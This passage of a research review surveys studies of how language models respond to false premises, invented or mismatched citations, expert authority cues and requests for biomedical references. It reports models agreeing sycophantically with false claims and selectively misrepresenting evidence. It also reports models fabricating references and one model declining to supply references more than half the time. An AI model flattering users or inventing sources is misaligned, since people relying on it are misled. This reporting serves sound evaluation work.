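Medical questions can be harder still. In *Cancer-Myth*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, three cancer doctors reviewed models' answers to real patients' questions. They found the answers generally accurate, but the models often missed false assumptions in the questions. A patient might ask, for example, how to cope with the side effects of a treatment that is wrong for their cancer. The researchers then built a test of 585 expert-checked questions with false premises. No model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected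 more than 43% of them. The researchers designed the questions to be difficult, so the figure does not show how often models miss false premises in ordinary conversations with patients.

Anthropic's tests found higher rates for some later models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results, gives 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are not comparable with Cancer-Myth's because the questions differ.

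Some small models handle false premises better than others. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model running on the user's own device made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. A Gemma model of similar size did so for about 26%.

### Why models go along with the premise

The simplest explanation is that the model has not stored who dissented in the case, or cannot recall it, and so has no basis for rejecting the false premise. This probably explains many of the false dissents, since the models could rarely name even the majority opinion's author. It also fits ChatGPT's original mistake about Ginsburg, which ChatGPT repeated when asked directly.

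But missing information can't explain why the models differed so much. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were equally bad at identifying who wrote Supreme Court opinions, and either could have answered that it was unsure who dissented. Yet GPT-4 accepted 69% of the false dissents, while GPT-3.5 accepted only 34%.

Two other explanations apply even when the model has learned the correct fact. It may treat a question's premise as settled and supply only the missing part. Next-word training would naturally produce this habit, because text that asks why a judge dissented is usually about a judge who did, and usually goes on to give the reasons. Alternatively, later training may have made the model too agreeable. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means going along with a user's beliefs even when the model would otherwise reject them.

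Researchers can distinguish these explanations from ignorance by asking a model directly whether the claim is true. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) did this with 15 models in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*. They collected false claims from chatbot conversations and social media, along with questions that took those claims for granted. In one example, a user asks how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid its radiation. They also turned the claims into multiple-choice questions, such as "Is this true?", and added matching true claims so that a model could not score well by always answering "false".

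Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 81.8% of the multiple-choice questions right, yet it reinforced the false premise in 57% of its answers to the original questions. If it lacked knowledge of about 18% of the claims, that gap would explain at most a third of those failures. This estimate is rough because the score covers true claims as well as false ones, and multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's knowledge. Asking whether a claim is true also hints that it might not be.

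*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found the same pattern in several languages. Models objected to false statements less often when a user wanted information than when the user asked them to check the statement, though the gap was smaller for the Qwen 3.5 models. When models did object, they often mixed the correction with agreement, so a user could easily miss it.

A model's knowledge still affects how it handles a false premise. Guo and colleagues measured how unsure three of the models were about each false claim, using the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice options. The less certain a model was, the worse it handled the premise, with correlations of about −0.5. For claims that first appeared in 2025, mostly after the models' training had ended, most models reinforced the falsehood in more than 70% of answers. Few of them suggested that the user check the claim. The tests with paper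 titles showed that models often store authorship poorly or have trouble recalling it, so they may often go along with a user who names the wrong author of an obscure work.

It is harder to tell whether a model accepts a false premise because it treats the premise as settled or because it is too agreeable. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each false claim in several forms. Some rewrites added a personal story or an argument for the claim, while others took the claim for granted without stating it. Models did worst on these unstated premises, spreading the falsehood in about 60% of answers. If agreeableness were the main cause, one would expect them to do worse on the versions with a story or an argument, so the result favours the idea that models treat premises as settled.

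In 57% of the 240 failures whose reasoning Sathyanathan and colleagues examined, the model expressed doubt and then supported the false claim anyway, which suggests it had not simply taken the claim as settled. In 43% of the failures, the model presented the evidence selectively or misrepresented it. The researchers suggest that models may treat agreement as what the user wants. That seems plausible, especially when the user demands a supporting report, though a model that was just following instructions would behave in much the same way.

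Both explanations may be right for different questions. Either way, training can reduce the problem. Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, was trained on questions with false premises and corrected such premises more often than Llama 3.1 did. Those training questions covered different subjects from the test questions, so the skill seems to carry over to some extent. Whether it would carry over to questions about authorship is unknown.

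The source a user gives for a false statement also affects the answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports fewer objections when a user credits an error to a textbook than to a friend. Textbooks are usually more reliable than friends, so this is not necessarily flattery, but it means a false attribution can make a model less likely to challenge a false claim. A citation can even change a model's verdict.

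A direct test for authorship would need four questions about the same case. For Obergefell, they could be:

- Who dissented?
- Did Ginsburg dissent?
- Why did Ginsburg dissent?
- Why did Scalia dissent?

A model that answers the first two questions correctly but still explains Ginsburg's supposed dissent has the relevant information and fails to use it. If it gets the first two wrong, missing information or failed recall is enough to explain the error. The last question has a true premise, so it would identify a model that rejects every premise.

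### Rejecting a correct premise

When Dahl and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether real Supreme Court cases existed, it answered no for 30% of them. After the researchers added three worked examples to the prompt, it answered no for practically all of them. A lawyer who believed these answers might drop a good precedent. The other models tended to confirm that any case existed, including invented ones.

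Newer models also fail to support true claims, though to a lesser degree. In Sathyanathan and colleagues' study, the reasoning models disagreed or stayed neutral in 14–30% of their answers about true claims. For Qwen 3 8B, reasoning raised the share of false claims it rejected from 55% to 67%, but lowered the share of true claims it supported from 77% to 70%. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model disagreeing more often, whether or not the user was wrong.

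A model that gets better at detecting false premises does not automatically become more cautious, and a model that rarely refuses can still answer badly. The on-device model wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, but it made up answers to most questions with false premises. It declined 31% of those, so it could tell the two kinds of question apart to some extent.

Zhu and colleagues measured the trade-off for cancer questions. They used an automatic method to find instructions that made models more alert to false premises, and the share of false premises the models corrected rose to 80%. But the models also claimed to find false premises in 41% of 150 questions that doctors had confirmed were sound, and their scores on other medical tests fell by a tenth.

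How often a model's objections are mistaken depends on how many questions have a false premise. If 10 out of 100 patients' questions did, a model at these rates would correct 8 of them and miss 2, but it would also wrongly object to about 37 of the 90 sound questions. More than four out of five of its objections would be mistaken. If false premises were rarer, that share would be even higher. Guo and colleagues estimated that only about one in 500 conversations in a large collection of real chats involved misinformation.

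## When a false citation is attached to a claim

A claim can still be true when the citation attached to it is false, whereas a false premise, such as the idea that Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell, is itself untrue. If someone cites a made-up study to show that water falling from the sky is called precipitation, the chatbot should accept the fact but question the study.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) used a benchmark called AuthorityBench to test how seven models handle such statements. They report that citations, real or invented, made every model less accurate overall, and that invented citations did the most damage to true claims. The second finding is surprising because a citation is supposed to make a claim more believable, but it may partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers.

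### Four combinations of claim and citation

The team collected 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, about half of them true. Most came from multiple-choice questions, where a false claim paired a question with one of its wrong answers. Each claim appeared once with a real citation and once with an invented one, which gave 220,564 prompts. The table shows the four combinations of claim and citation for a science question, with citations chosen for this example.

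| | Real citation | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | According to Jergas and Baethge (2015), water falling from the sky is called precipitation. | According to Venstrup et al. (2014), water falling from the sky is called precipitation. |
| False claim | According to Jergas and Baethge (2015), water falling from the sky is called erosion. | According to Venstrup et al. (2014), water falling from the sky is called erosion. |

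Jergas and Baethge's paper exists, but it is about references in medical journals, not rain. The example represents the benchmark fairly, because half of the benchmark's citations came from a different field than the claim. "Real" therefore means only that the publication exists, and many of the real citations don't support the claims they are attached to.

The researchers also presented each claim without a citation, for comparison. Three small models answered the full set, and the other four answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer contained a hallucination, returning only a yes or no. The researchers told it whether each claim was true.

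### More errors on true claims

Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points:

| Model | Errors on true claims with an invented citation | Rise compared with no citation (points) | Errors on false claims with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | 17.0% |
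| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | 19.4% |

According to the paper, every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, but its figures show that Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims with no citation.

Real citations also raised error rates on true claims in six of the seven models, by 3 to 16 points. On false claims, invented citations lowered the error rates of Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude by up to 14 points, raised those of Phi-4 and the two Gemma models by up to 5 points, and had no clear effect on DeepSeek.

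The journal's prestige made almost no difference. The researchers sorted 480 publications into four tiers, and error rates varied by less than 4 points between tiers, in no consistent order. Authors' surnames also had little effect. The position of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the models, while giving only an author and year was the safest for six.

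Legal claims were the least affected, but the field of the cited source made a large difference. DeepSeek made errors on 7% of legal claims when the citation was also legal and on 36% when the citation came from another field. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the formal style of legal citations makes models more careful. Alternatively, models may detect when a medical paper is cited for a point of law.

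### Denying the fact or doubting the source

A model might reply to the Venstrup example that it knows of no such study. That is a good answer, but a judge limited to yes or no could mark it as denying a true claim. The paper describes the information the judge received but doesn't include the judge's instructions, so it is unclear how the judge treated such replies. Two researchers also labelled 1,500 answers and agreed on 90.7% of them, but this doesn't resolve the question, because two people can agree on a label that confuses the fact with the source.

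Some results suggest that doubts did count as errors. For Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude, invented citations raised errors on true claims and lowered them on false ones. This would happen if a dubious source made the models more sceptical of everything in the prompt. These three models also had the largest rises in errors on true claims.

The general-knowledge results support the same interpretation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error rate of 77% on true claims with invented citations. The claims were short statements based on Wikipedia, so it seems more likely that the model often objected to the source than that it rejected three-quarters of the claims. Even without citations, the judge found errors in 32% of Claude's answers about true claims, compared with 17% for false ones, so the judge may have been marking caution as error throughout.

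The real citations do not rule this out. For general-knowledge claims, the team used real citations from the other three fields, because Wikipedia articles lack the required citation records. A model is right to object when a medical paper is cited for a fact about a film. A fair comparison would need true claims with real sources that support them.

Doubt cannot explain all the errors, since Phi-4 and the Gemma models also made slightly more errors on false claims. Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations made the models less accurate, which is right if the models denied true facts. But the models may have accepted the facts and questioned the sources, in which case the benchmark penalised them for noticing bad citations. The team could find out which happened by scoring the existing answers twice, once for the claim and once for the citation.

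### The same problem in FalseCite

An earlier benchmark, FalseCite, used only false claims. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) attached well-known names, such as Reuters or the World Health Organization, to about 82,000 of them. They paired claims and sources either at random or by topic.

| Model | No citation | Random citation | Citation matched by topic |
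|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |

These error rates suggest that a false citation makes a model much more likely to accept a false claim. For example, GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected the statement that a Canadian created Darth Vader. But when the prompt falsely credited the same statement to Associated Press analysts, the model called George Lucas a Canadian filmmaker and added a description of what the analysts' "research" had highlighted.

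The scoring is doubtful here too. Mao and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to grade the claim, not the citation. Yet their examples of hallucination include a GPT-4o-mini answer that correctly identified water falling from the sky as precipitation or rain and questioned the WHO's supposed data. An answer that called Led Zeppelin a rock band "according to the World Health Organization" counted as correct. GPT-4.1 also tended to mark answers wrong when the citation was implausible, which may be why random citations appear to do more harm than matched ones.

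FalseCite and AuthorityBench also report opposite effects for false claims. Citations greatly increased GPT-4o-mini's errors in FalseCite but reduced GPT-5.4 mini's in AuthorityBench. The newer model may be less likely to accept a claim because it has a citation, but the difference could also come from the studies' different judges and prompts.

### When an expert picks the wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions avoid the need for a judge, because a program can check which option the model picked. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages. They then asked each question again with an added sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option C", where C was wrong. They measured

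switch rate = switches to the named wrong option / questions first answered correctly,

leaving out invalid answers. The models switched in 41.1% of cases when the sentence named an expert, and in 12.5% when it said that most people had chosen the option.

| Model | Another AI assistant | Student | Most people | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 37.0% |
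| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 66.0% |

These models clearly responded to the kind of source, since the wrong option was the same each time. The low rates are less certain, because Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often an irrelevant sentence would cause the same switch. The expert rate would probably be lower in English alone, because Claude switched in 3.8% of English cases but 14.2% overall, averaged over the four sources.

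Switching can also be reasonable. The models answered only about half the questions correctly without help, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. Imagine a question with ten options, where a model is 60% sure of A and considers the other nine equally likely. If a source that is right 90% of the time picks C, and its errors are spread evenly, then C becomes six times as likely as A:

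(0.4/9 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.1/9) = 6.

If the source is right only 20% of the time, A is still six times as likely as C, so a model that weighs sources sensibly should switch much more often for the first source than for the second.

Ravikiran and Vohra told models how often an unnamed source was correct. Gemma's switch rate rose from 1.3% for a source that was right 20% of the time to 58.6% for one that was right 90% of the time, and Claude's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. Qwen switched about as often for the unreliable source (27.3%) as for the reliable one (25.9%), and GPT-5.4 rarely switched for either. Qwen seems to have reacted to the presence of a source, while Gemma and Claude took into account its stated reliability, which none of the models could check.

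Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the source's expertise in finer steps. On medical exam questions, a wrong suggestion attributed to a first-year medical student lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek-R1 model by 2 points, while one attributed to a board-certified physician lowered it by 36. The attribution to a physician also made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On law exam questions, a wrong suggestion attributed to a senior legal counsel cut Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 46% to about 6%.

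This contrasts with AuthorityBench, where journal prestige had no effect and legal claims held up best. A professional title suggests that someone knows the answer, whereas a journal's name is little evidence of whether a particular sentence is right. The tasks also differ, since a model that must pick an option cannot accept the claim while questioning its source.

### Memory against the text in front of the model

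A model may answer from a false statement in its input rather than from what it has learned, even when the statement has no named source. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts that made a false claim, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the fact. They also ran this test with 500 books attributed to the wrong authors.

On average, the models gave the author they had learned in only 18% of cases. This figure overstates how easily the prompt misled them, because the smallest models could not name the authors even without the false statement. Later training raised the share of remembered authors by 62 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model but lowered it by 60 points for a Qwen model of the same size.

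The wording of the question mattered just as much. Given the same false statement, Qwen3 14B never gave the correct capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". The researchers used raw text without chat formatting, so the exact figures may not apply to chatbots.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, looked for the cause inside four open models. They wrote an authoritative version of each false claim ("The grass is definitely purple") and a weak version that called the claim an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5 7B followed the authoritative version in 90% of cases and the weak one in 14%.

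The researchers found a direction in the hidden states that separated the two versions. In three of the models, they then swapped the values along this direction between matching prompts. Adding together the effects of swapping each way, they report closing 68% of the gap for Qwen, 56% for Llama and 30% for OLMo, so each swap alone moved the answers about a third of the way for Qwen and less for the others. Directions found with one kind of cue, such as wording, also worked for others, including cited evidence, but they worked much less well on a different set of facts. A model therefore seems to carry a signal for how authoritative a statement sounds, and the signal affects whether the model treats the statement as true.

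### Checking a source or reacting to it

None of these models could look up sources, so they could not have confirmed that an unfamiliar study was invented. But some checks need only the text. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested one such check by giving six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one scenario, an analyst reported a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide. For a rate of 75%, a sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide.

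When asked to review that claim alone, the models identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of cases. When they had to combine the four sources into one estimate, the impossible figures influenced them almost as much as valid ones. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, across three subjects. In the retention scenario, the models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the statistics in only 12–29% of cases, and often relied on the analyst anyway.

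Telling the models exactly which checks to make helped some of them. Opus's score fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and by 0.18 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions produced only general suspicion, because trust in valid statistics also fell, but this is too strong for Opus. In one of the other subjects, most models rarely spotted the flaw even when they reviewed the claim alone, so the problem there was partly a lack of skill.

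Models also fail to apply their own judgments of a source's quality. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found that models could identify which kinds of website were more trustworthy. But when the only relevant document was unreliable, such as fan fiction, most models repeated its claims nearly every time, despite instructions to ignore unreliable sources. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and models that reasoned step by step did best. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source could reverse this preference.

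Models therefore respond to a source's title, stated reliability, style and probably its fit with the claim, as well as to its presence. But these are mostly signs of how credible a source appears, and models often skip checks that they can do when asked. Having a model review each source separately before combining them might help, but it would not be enough on its own, because the models in Pradhan and Goley's study also criticised every valid claim they reviewed.

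## Supplying a missing biomedical reference: 26 models compared

In the tests with invented citations, the researchers put the citation in the prompt. A writer may instead ask a chatbot to supply a reference for a sentence. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on this task. The models invented more than half of the references, and when they named a real paper, they often got its authors wrong.

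### How the test worked

The team took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, from cardiology to public health, and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. The team had earlier found 50 of these references to be fabricated. The other 19 were real. Eight developers had released the 26 models between March 2023 and May 2026, and none of the models could search the web. The team asked each model for the complete reference, including the title, authors, journal, year and either a DOI or the paper's number in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They used two wordings of the request, repeated the runs and collected 24,518 usable answers.

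A program looked up every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and the researchers checked possible matches by hand. They then sorted the answers into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title belongs to a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
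| Fabricated | The title is in none of the four databases | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

One partial match had the exact title of a cardiovascular study of fat tissue but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Verifiable references can also contain errors, and only 14.9% of all answers were verifiable and had the right journal, year and authors.

Even that figure probably overstates how many of the references a writer could use, because the models did not have to name the missing reference or even a relevant paper. A model that answered every passage with the same famous paper, correctly cited, would have scored 100%. Topaz and colleagues did not score relevance because several papers may support the same sentence, and judging relevance takes experts.

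The models did not seem to be repeating fabricated references from their training text. For the 50 passages published with a fabricated reference, the models' titles were little like the original ones, and their identifiers almost never matched.

### Large differences between models

The table shows ten of the 26 models. The last column covers only verifiable references that named at least one individual author.

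| Model | Released | Verifiable | Fabricated | Declined | Author list right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 77.6% | 18.5% | 0.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 76.6% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 75.8% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 68.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | Apr 2026 | 49.0% | 40.2% | 0.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.1% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 34.8% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 73.5% |
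| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 34.6% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 55.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | 24.2% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Mistral Small | Mar 2026 | 10.8% | 71.4% | 0.0% | 42.4% |
| Ministral 3B | Dec 2025 | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.0% | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 54.6% of its answers right in every field, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1%. Eleven of the 26 models scored below 10%. Among models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest always produced the fewest verifiable references.

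The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers and got every field right in 31.8%. These averages depend heavily on which models the team chose, because Mistral Small alone produced about half of the group's fabricated references.

The rates also depend on what the user asks for. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models in four fields, including biomedicine. All ten invented references more often when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. When Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Topaz and colleagues asked for complete references, which may have made the results worse. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026), a small study of 36 documents from four chatbots,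 found more invalid references under stricter citation requirements. With looser requirements, the chatbots more often made unsupported claims instead.

### When a model declines half the time

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of its answers, stating that it could not give reliable details. Among the references it did supply, the rate was

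10.2 / (100 − 52.1) = 21.3%.

By the same calculation, the rate was 13.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 18.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, so a reference from Opus 4.8 was somewhat more likely to be invented than one from these three models.

Of the references Opus 4.8 supplied, 73% were verifiable, compared with 78% of those from Opus 4.6. This is surprising, because a model that declined mainly when it was about to invent a reference would supply better ones the rest of the time. Opus 4.8 may have declined almost regardless of whether it knew a suitable paper, or it may have known fewer papers to begin with. The 73% is a rough estimate, because Opus 4.8 gave only 382 answers, the fewest of any model.

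Declining may still be worthwhile if an invented reference does enough harm. Suppose a verifiable reference earns one point, a fabricated one loses k points and any other response scores zero. Per 100 requests, Opus 4.8 would score 34.8 − 10.2k and Opus 4.6 would score 77.6 − 18.5k. Opus 4.8 would score higher only if k were above about 5. To beat Sonnet 4.5, it would need k to be about 15.

### Are authors harder than journals and years?

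Among the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right author list. Topaz and colleagues conclude that locating a source and attributing it are separate abilities. If so, this would be good evidence that models are particularly weak at attribution.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A reference has one journal and one year, but a list of authors is right only if every name in it is. If a model gets each name right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets a list of n names right with probability pⁿ. For five names and p = 0.88,

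0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53,

which is close to the observed 51.7%. With ten names, each would have to be right about 94% of the time, which is not far below the figures for journals and years.

The errors do not seem to be independent, though. The wrong lists typically started with the right first author and continued with invented coauthors. In Niimi's example from computer science, GPT-4.1 reproduced the title and first author of the paper "Mega" but made up the other authors. Suppose every list has five names, half the lists are entirely right, and the other half have only the first author right. The models would then get each coauthor right only 50% of the time, not 88%. Each wrong list would have four wrong names, so strict scoring would not be to blame. This pattern fits Niimi's broader finding that GPT-4.1 recalls first authors at much lower citation counts than coauthors.

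Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers about equally often, but Opus got 78.7% of the author lists right and Sonnet only 28.7%. The same scoring rules applied to both, so Sonnet seems to have learned many papers' titles and identifiers without their coauthors. Similarly, GPT-4o produced almost twice as many verifiable references as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but both models named a real paper with the right authors in only about 13–14% of their answers.

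Another possible explanation for these gaps is that some models listed fewer names. The researchers accepted lists that ended early with "et al.", so a model could get credit for a single correct name. If both Claude models got each name right 78% of the time, one that gave a single name would score 78% and one that gave five would score 29%, almost exactly the real results. Such a large difference in length seems unlikely because the researchers had asked for complete references, but they do not report how many names each model listed.

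The high scores for journals and years overstate the models' accuracy because they cover only verifiable references. These had to have a working identifier, and a model that has memorised a paper's identifier has probably memorised its journal and year as well. Many DOIs contain an abbreviation of the journal's name, and some contain the year. About two-fifths of the verifiable references qualified only because of their DOI. In partial matches, where the identifier was wrong or missing, the journal was right in 67.7% of cases and the year in 65.0%. Across all real papers, the figures are about 89% and 87%. Topaz and colleagues do not give the accuracy of author lists in partial matches.

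### Other studies find a smaller gap

Several other studies have compared errors in the same bibliographic fields. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked references from two early OpenAI models. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, collected 2,736 references on orthopaedic treatment from a chatbot that could search the web. The table shows how often each field was wrong for these studies and for the bibliographic entries that Rao and Callison-Burch obtained from three models with search.

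| Study | Model | Authors | Journal | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, verifiable references | 26 models | 48.3% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 14% | 14% | 22% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 6% | 4% | 16% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14.9% | 15.2% | 23.4% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, search available | 16.2% | 18.9% | 7.2% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Three models with search | 20.4% | 12.4% | 11.7% |

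Walters and Wilder found that author lists were wrong about as often as journals and less often than years, as did Linardon's team. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, author lists were wrong slightly less often than journals but more than twice as often as years. Only Rao and Callison-Burch found more errors in author lists than in either of the other two fields, and the margin was much smaller than in the missing-reference test. Some of the difference comes from how studies defined a real reference. Walters and Wilder and Linardon's team counted a reference as real only if both its title and its authors closely matched a publication. A reference with a real title but invented authors could therefore be counted as fabricated, which would make author lists in the remaining references look more accurate.

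That cannot be the whole explanation for GPT-4o, which both Linardon's and Topaz's teams tested. Linardon and colleagues found 35 fabricated references and 141 real ones, of which 120 had the right authors. Even if all 35 fabricated references were real papers listed with the wrong authors, GPT-4o would have got 120 of 176 author lists right, or 68%. In the test with missing references, it got 29.8% right. The choice of papers may account for much of the remaining gap. A model writing a general review of depression can cite the best-known work, while a passage from a specialised paper often needs a more obscure reference. In Linardon's study, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, but 28% and 29% on the two less studied disorders.

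With search, most of the gap in Rao and Callison-Burch's data comes from strict scoring of author lists. The 20.4% in the table is from their stricter test, which required all surnames to match. Among the entries that had the right first author but failed this test, a third had shortened lists and another 27% had only formatting differences, such as a missing accent or prefix. Counting these as correct would raise author accuracy to about 86%, close to the 88% for journals and years. The prompts supplied the first author but not the coauthors.

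The missing-reference test therefore shows that models without search have trouble with coauthors, but not that they have more trouble with people than with other details that are hard to guess. A paper's topic suggests which journals might have published it and roughly when. Niimi found no link between how often people cite a paper and whether GPT-4.1 gets its year right, and suspects that the model often guesses the year from the topic. Coauthors are much harder to guess from the topic, and PubMed numbers are arbitrary, so the topic doesn't help with them at all. The models in the missing-reference test gave a correct PubMed number for only about 42% of the real papers they named. The comparison with author lists is loose, because some of those papers may not be in PubMed and a model could supply a DOI instead, but it gives no reason to think that names are harder to recall than other arbitrary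 details.

### Does the source support the medical claim?

A chatbot that answers a medical question can cite a real paper, with every detail of the citation correct, for something the paper doesn't say. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to look for such citations. They applied it to seven models, using 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

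Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the answer. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements were not supported by its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors who independently assessed the material reached similar results.

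Human authors also misreport their sources, but probably less often than this. In Baethge and Jergas's review of medical papers, 16.9% of the uses of a source were inaccurate, counting minor errors. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different rules. A statement may also be true even if the cited source doesn't support it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested newer models on a stricter task. They gave 14 models relevant sections from four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, along with 222 clinical questions. The models had to follow each medical claim with a supporting word-for-word quote, so a clinician could check the claim without opening the guideline.

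A program checked whether each quote appeared in the cited section, ignoring small differences in formatting. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged whether the quotes supported every detail of the claim. When they supported only part of it, DeepSeek searched the sections again for text that supported the rest. The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed.

| Model | Has a genuine quote | Quote supports the whole claim | Supported after a further search |
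|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Nearly all of the stronger models' quotes were genuine, but many didn't cover every detail of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a doctor should counsel a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. Less often, a model turned a mild recommendation into a strong one or extended advice for one group of patients to everyone.

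The last column suggests that the stronger models took most of their claims from the guidelines but quoted too little of them. Longer claims were harder to support. Opus 5 wrote more of these than GPT-5.4, but it also did worse on claims of similar length. Most models improved when the researchers explicitly asked for quotes that covered every point, though a gap remained.

DeepSeek's judgments agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims. However, the conditions favoured the models, because another model had written the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers. A chatbot searching the web may find nothing that answers the question.

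### What a clinician has to check

References can reassure doctors before anyone has checked them. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they judged a chatbot's answers by gut feeling, by rereading them, or by challenging the chatbot with more questions. Some also looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security. One Dutch doctor preferred the chatbot Perplexity because it showed its sources. More questions may expose a contradiction, but they don't show what a source contains.

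*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI-generated health information, found that models often gave no references unless users asked for them, so patients may have even less to check an answer against.

A clinician who wants to rely on a cited claim needs to check four things:

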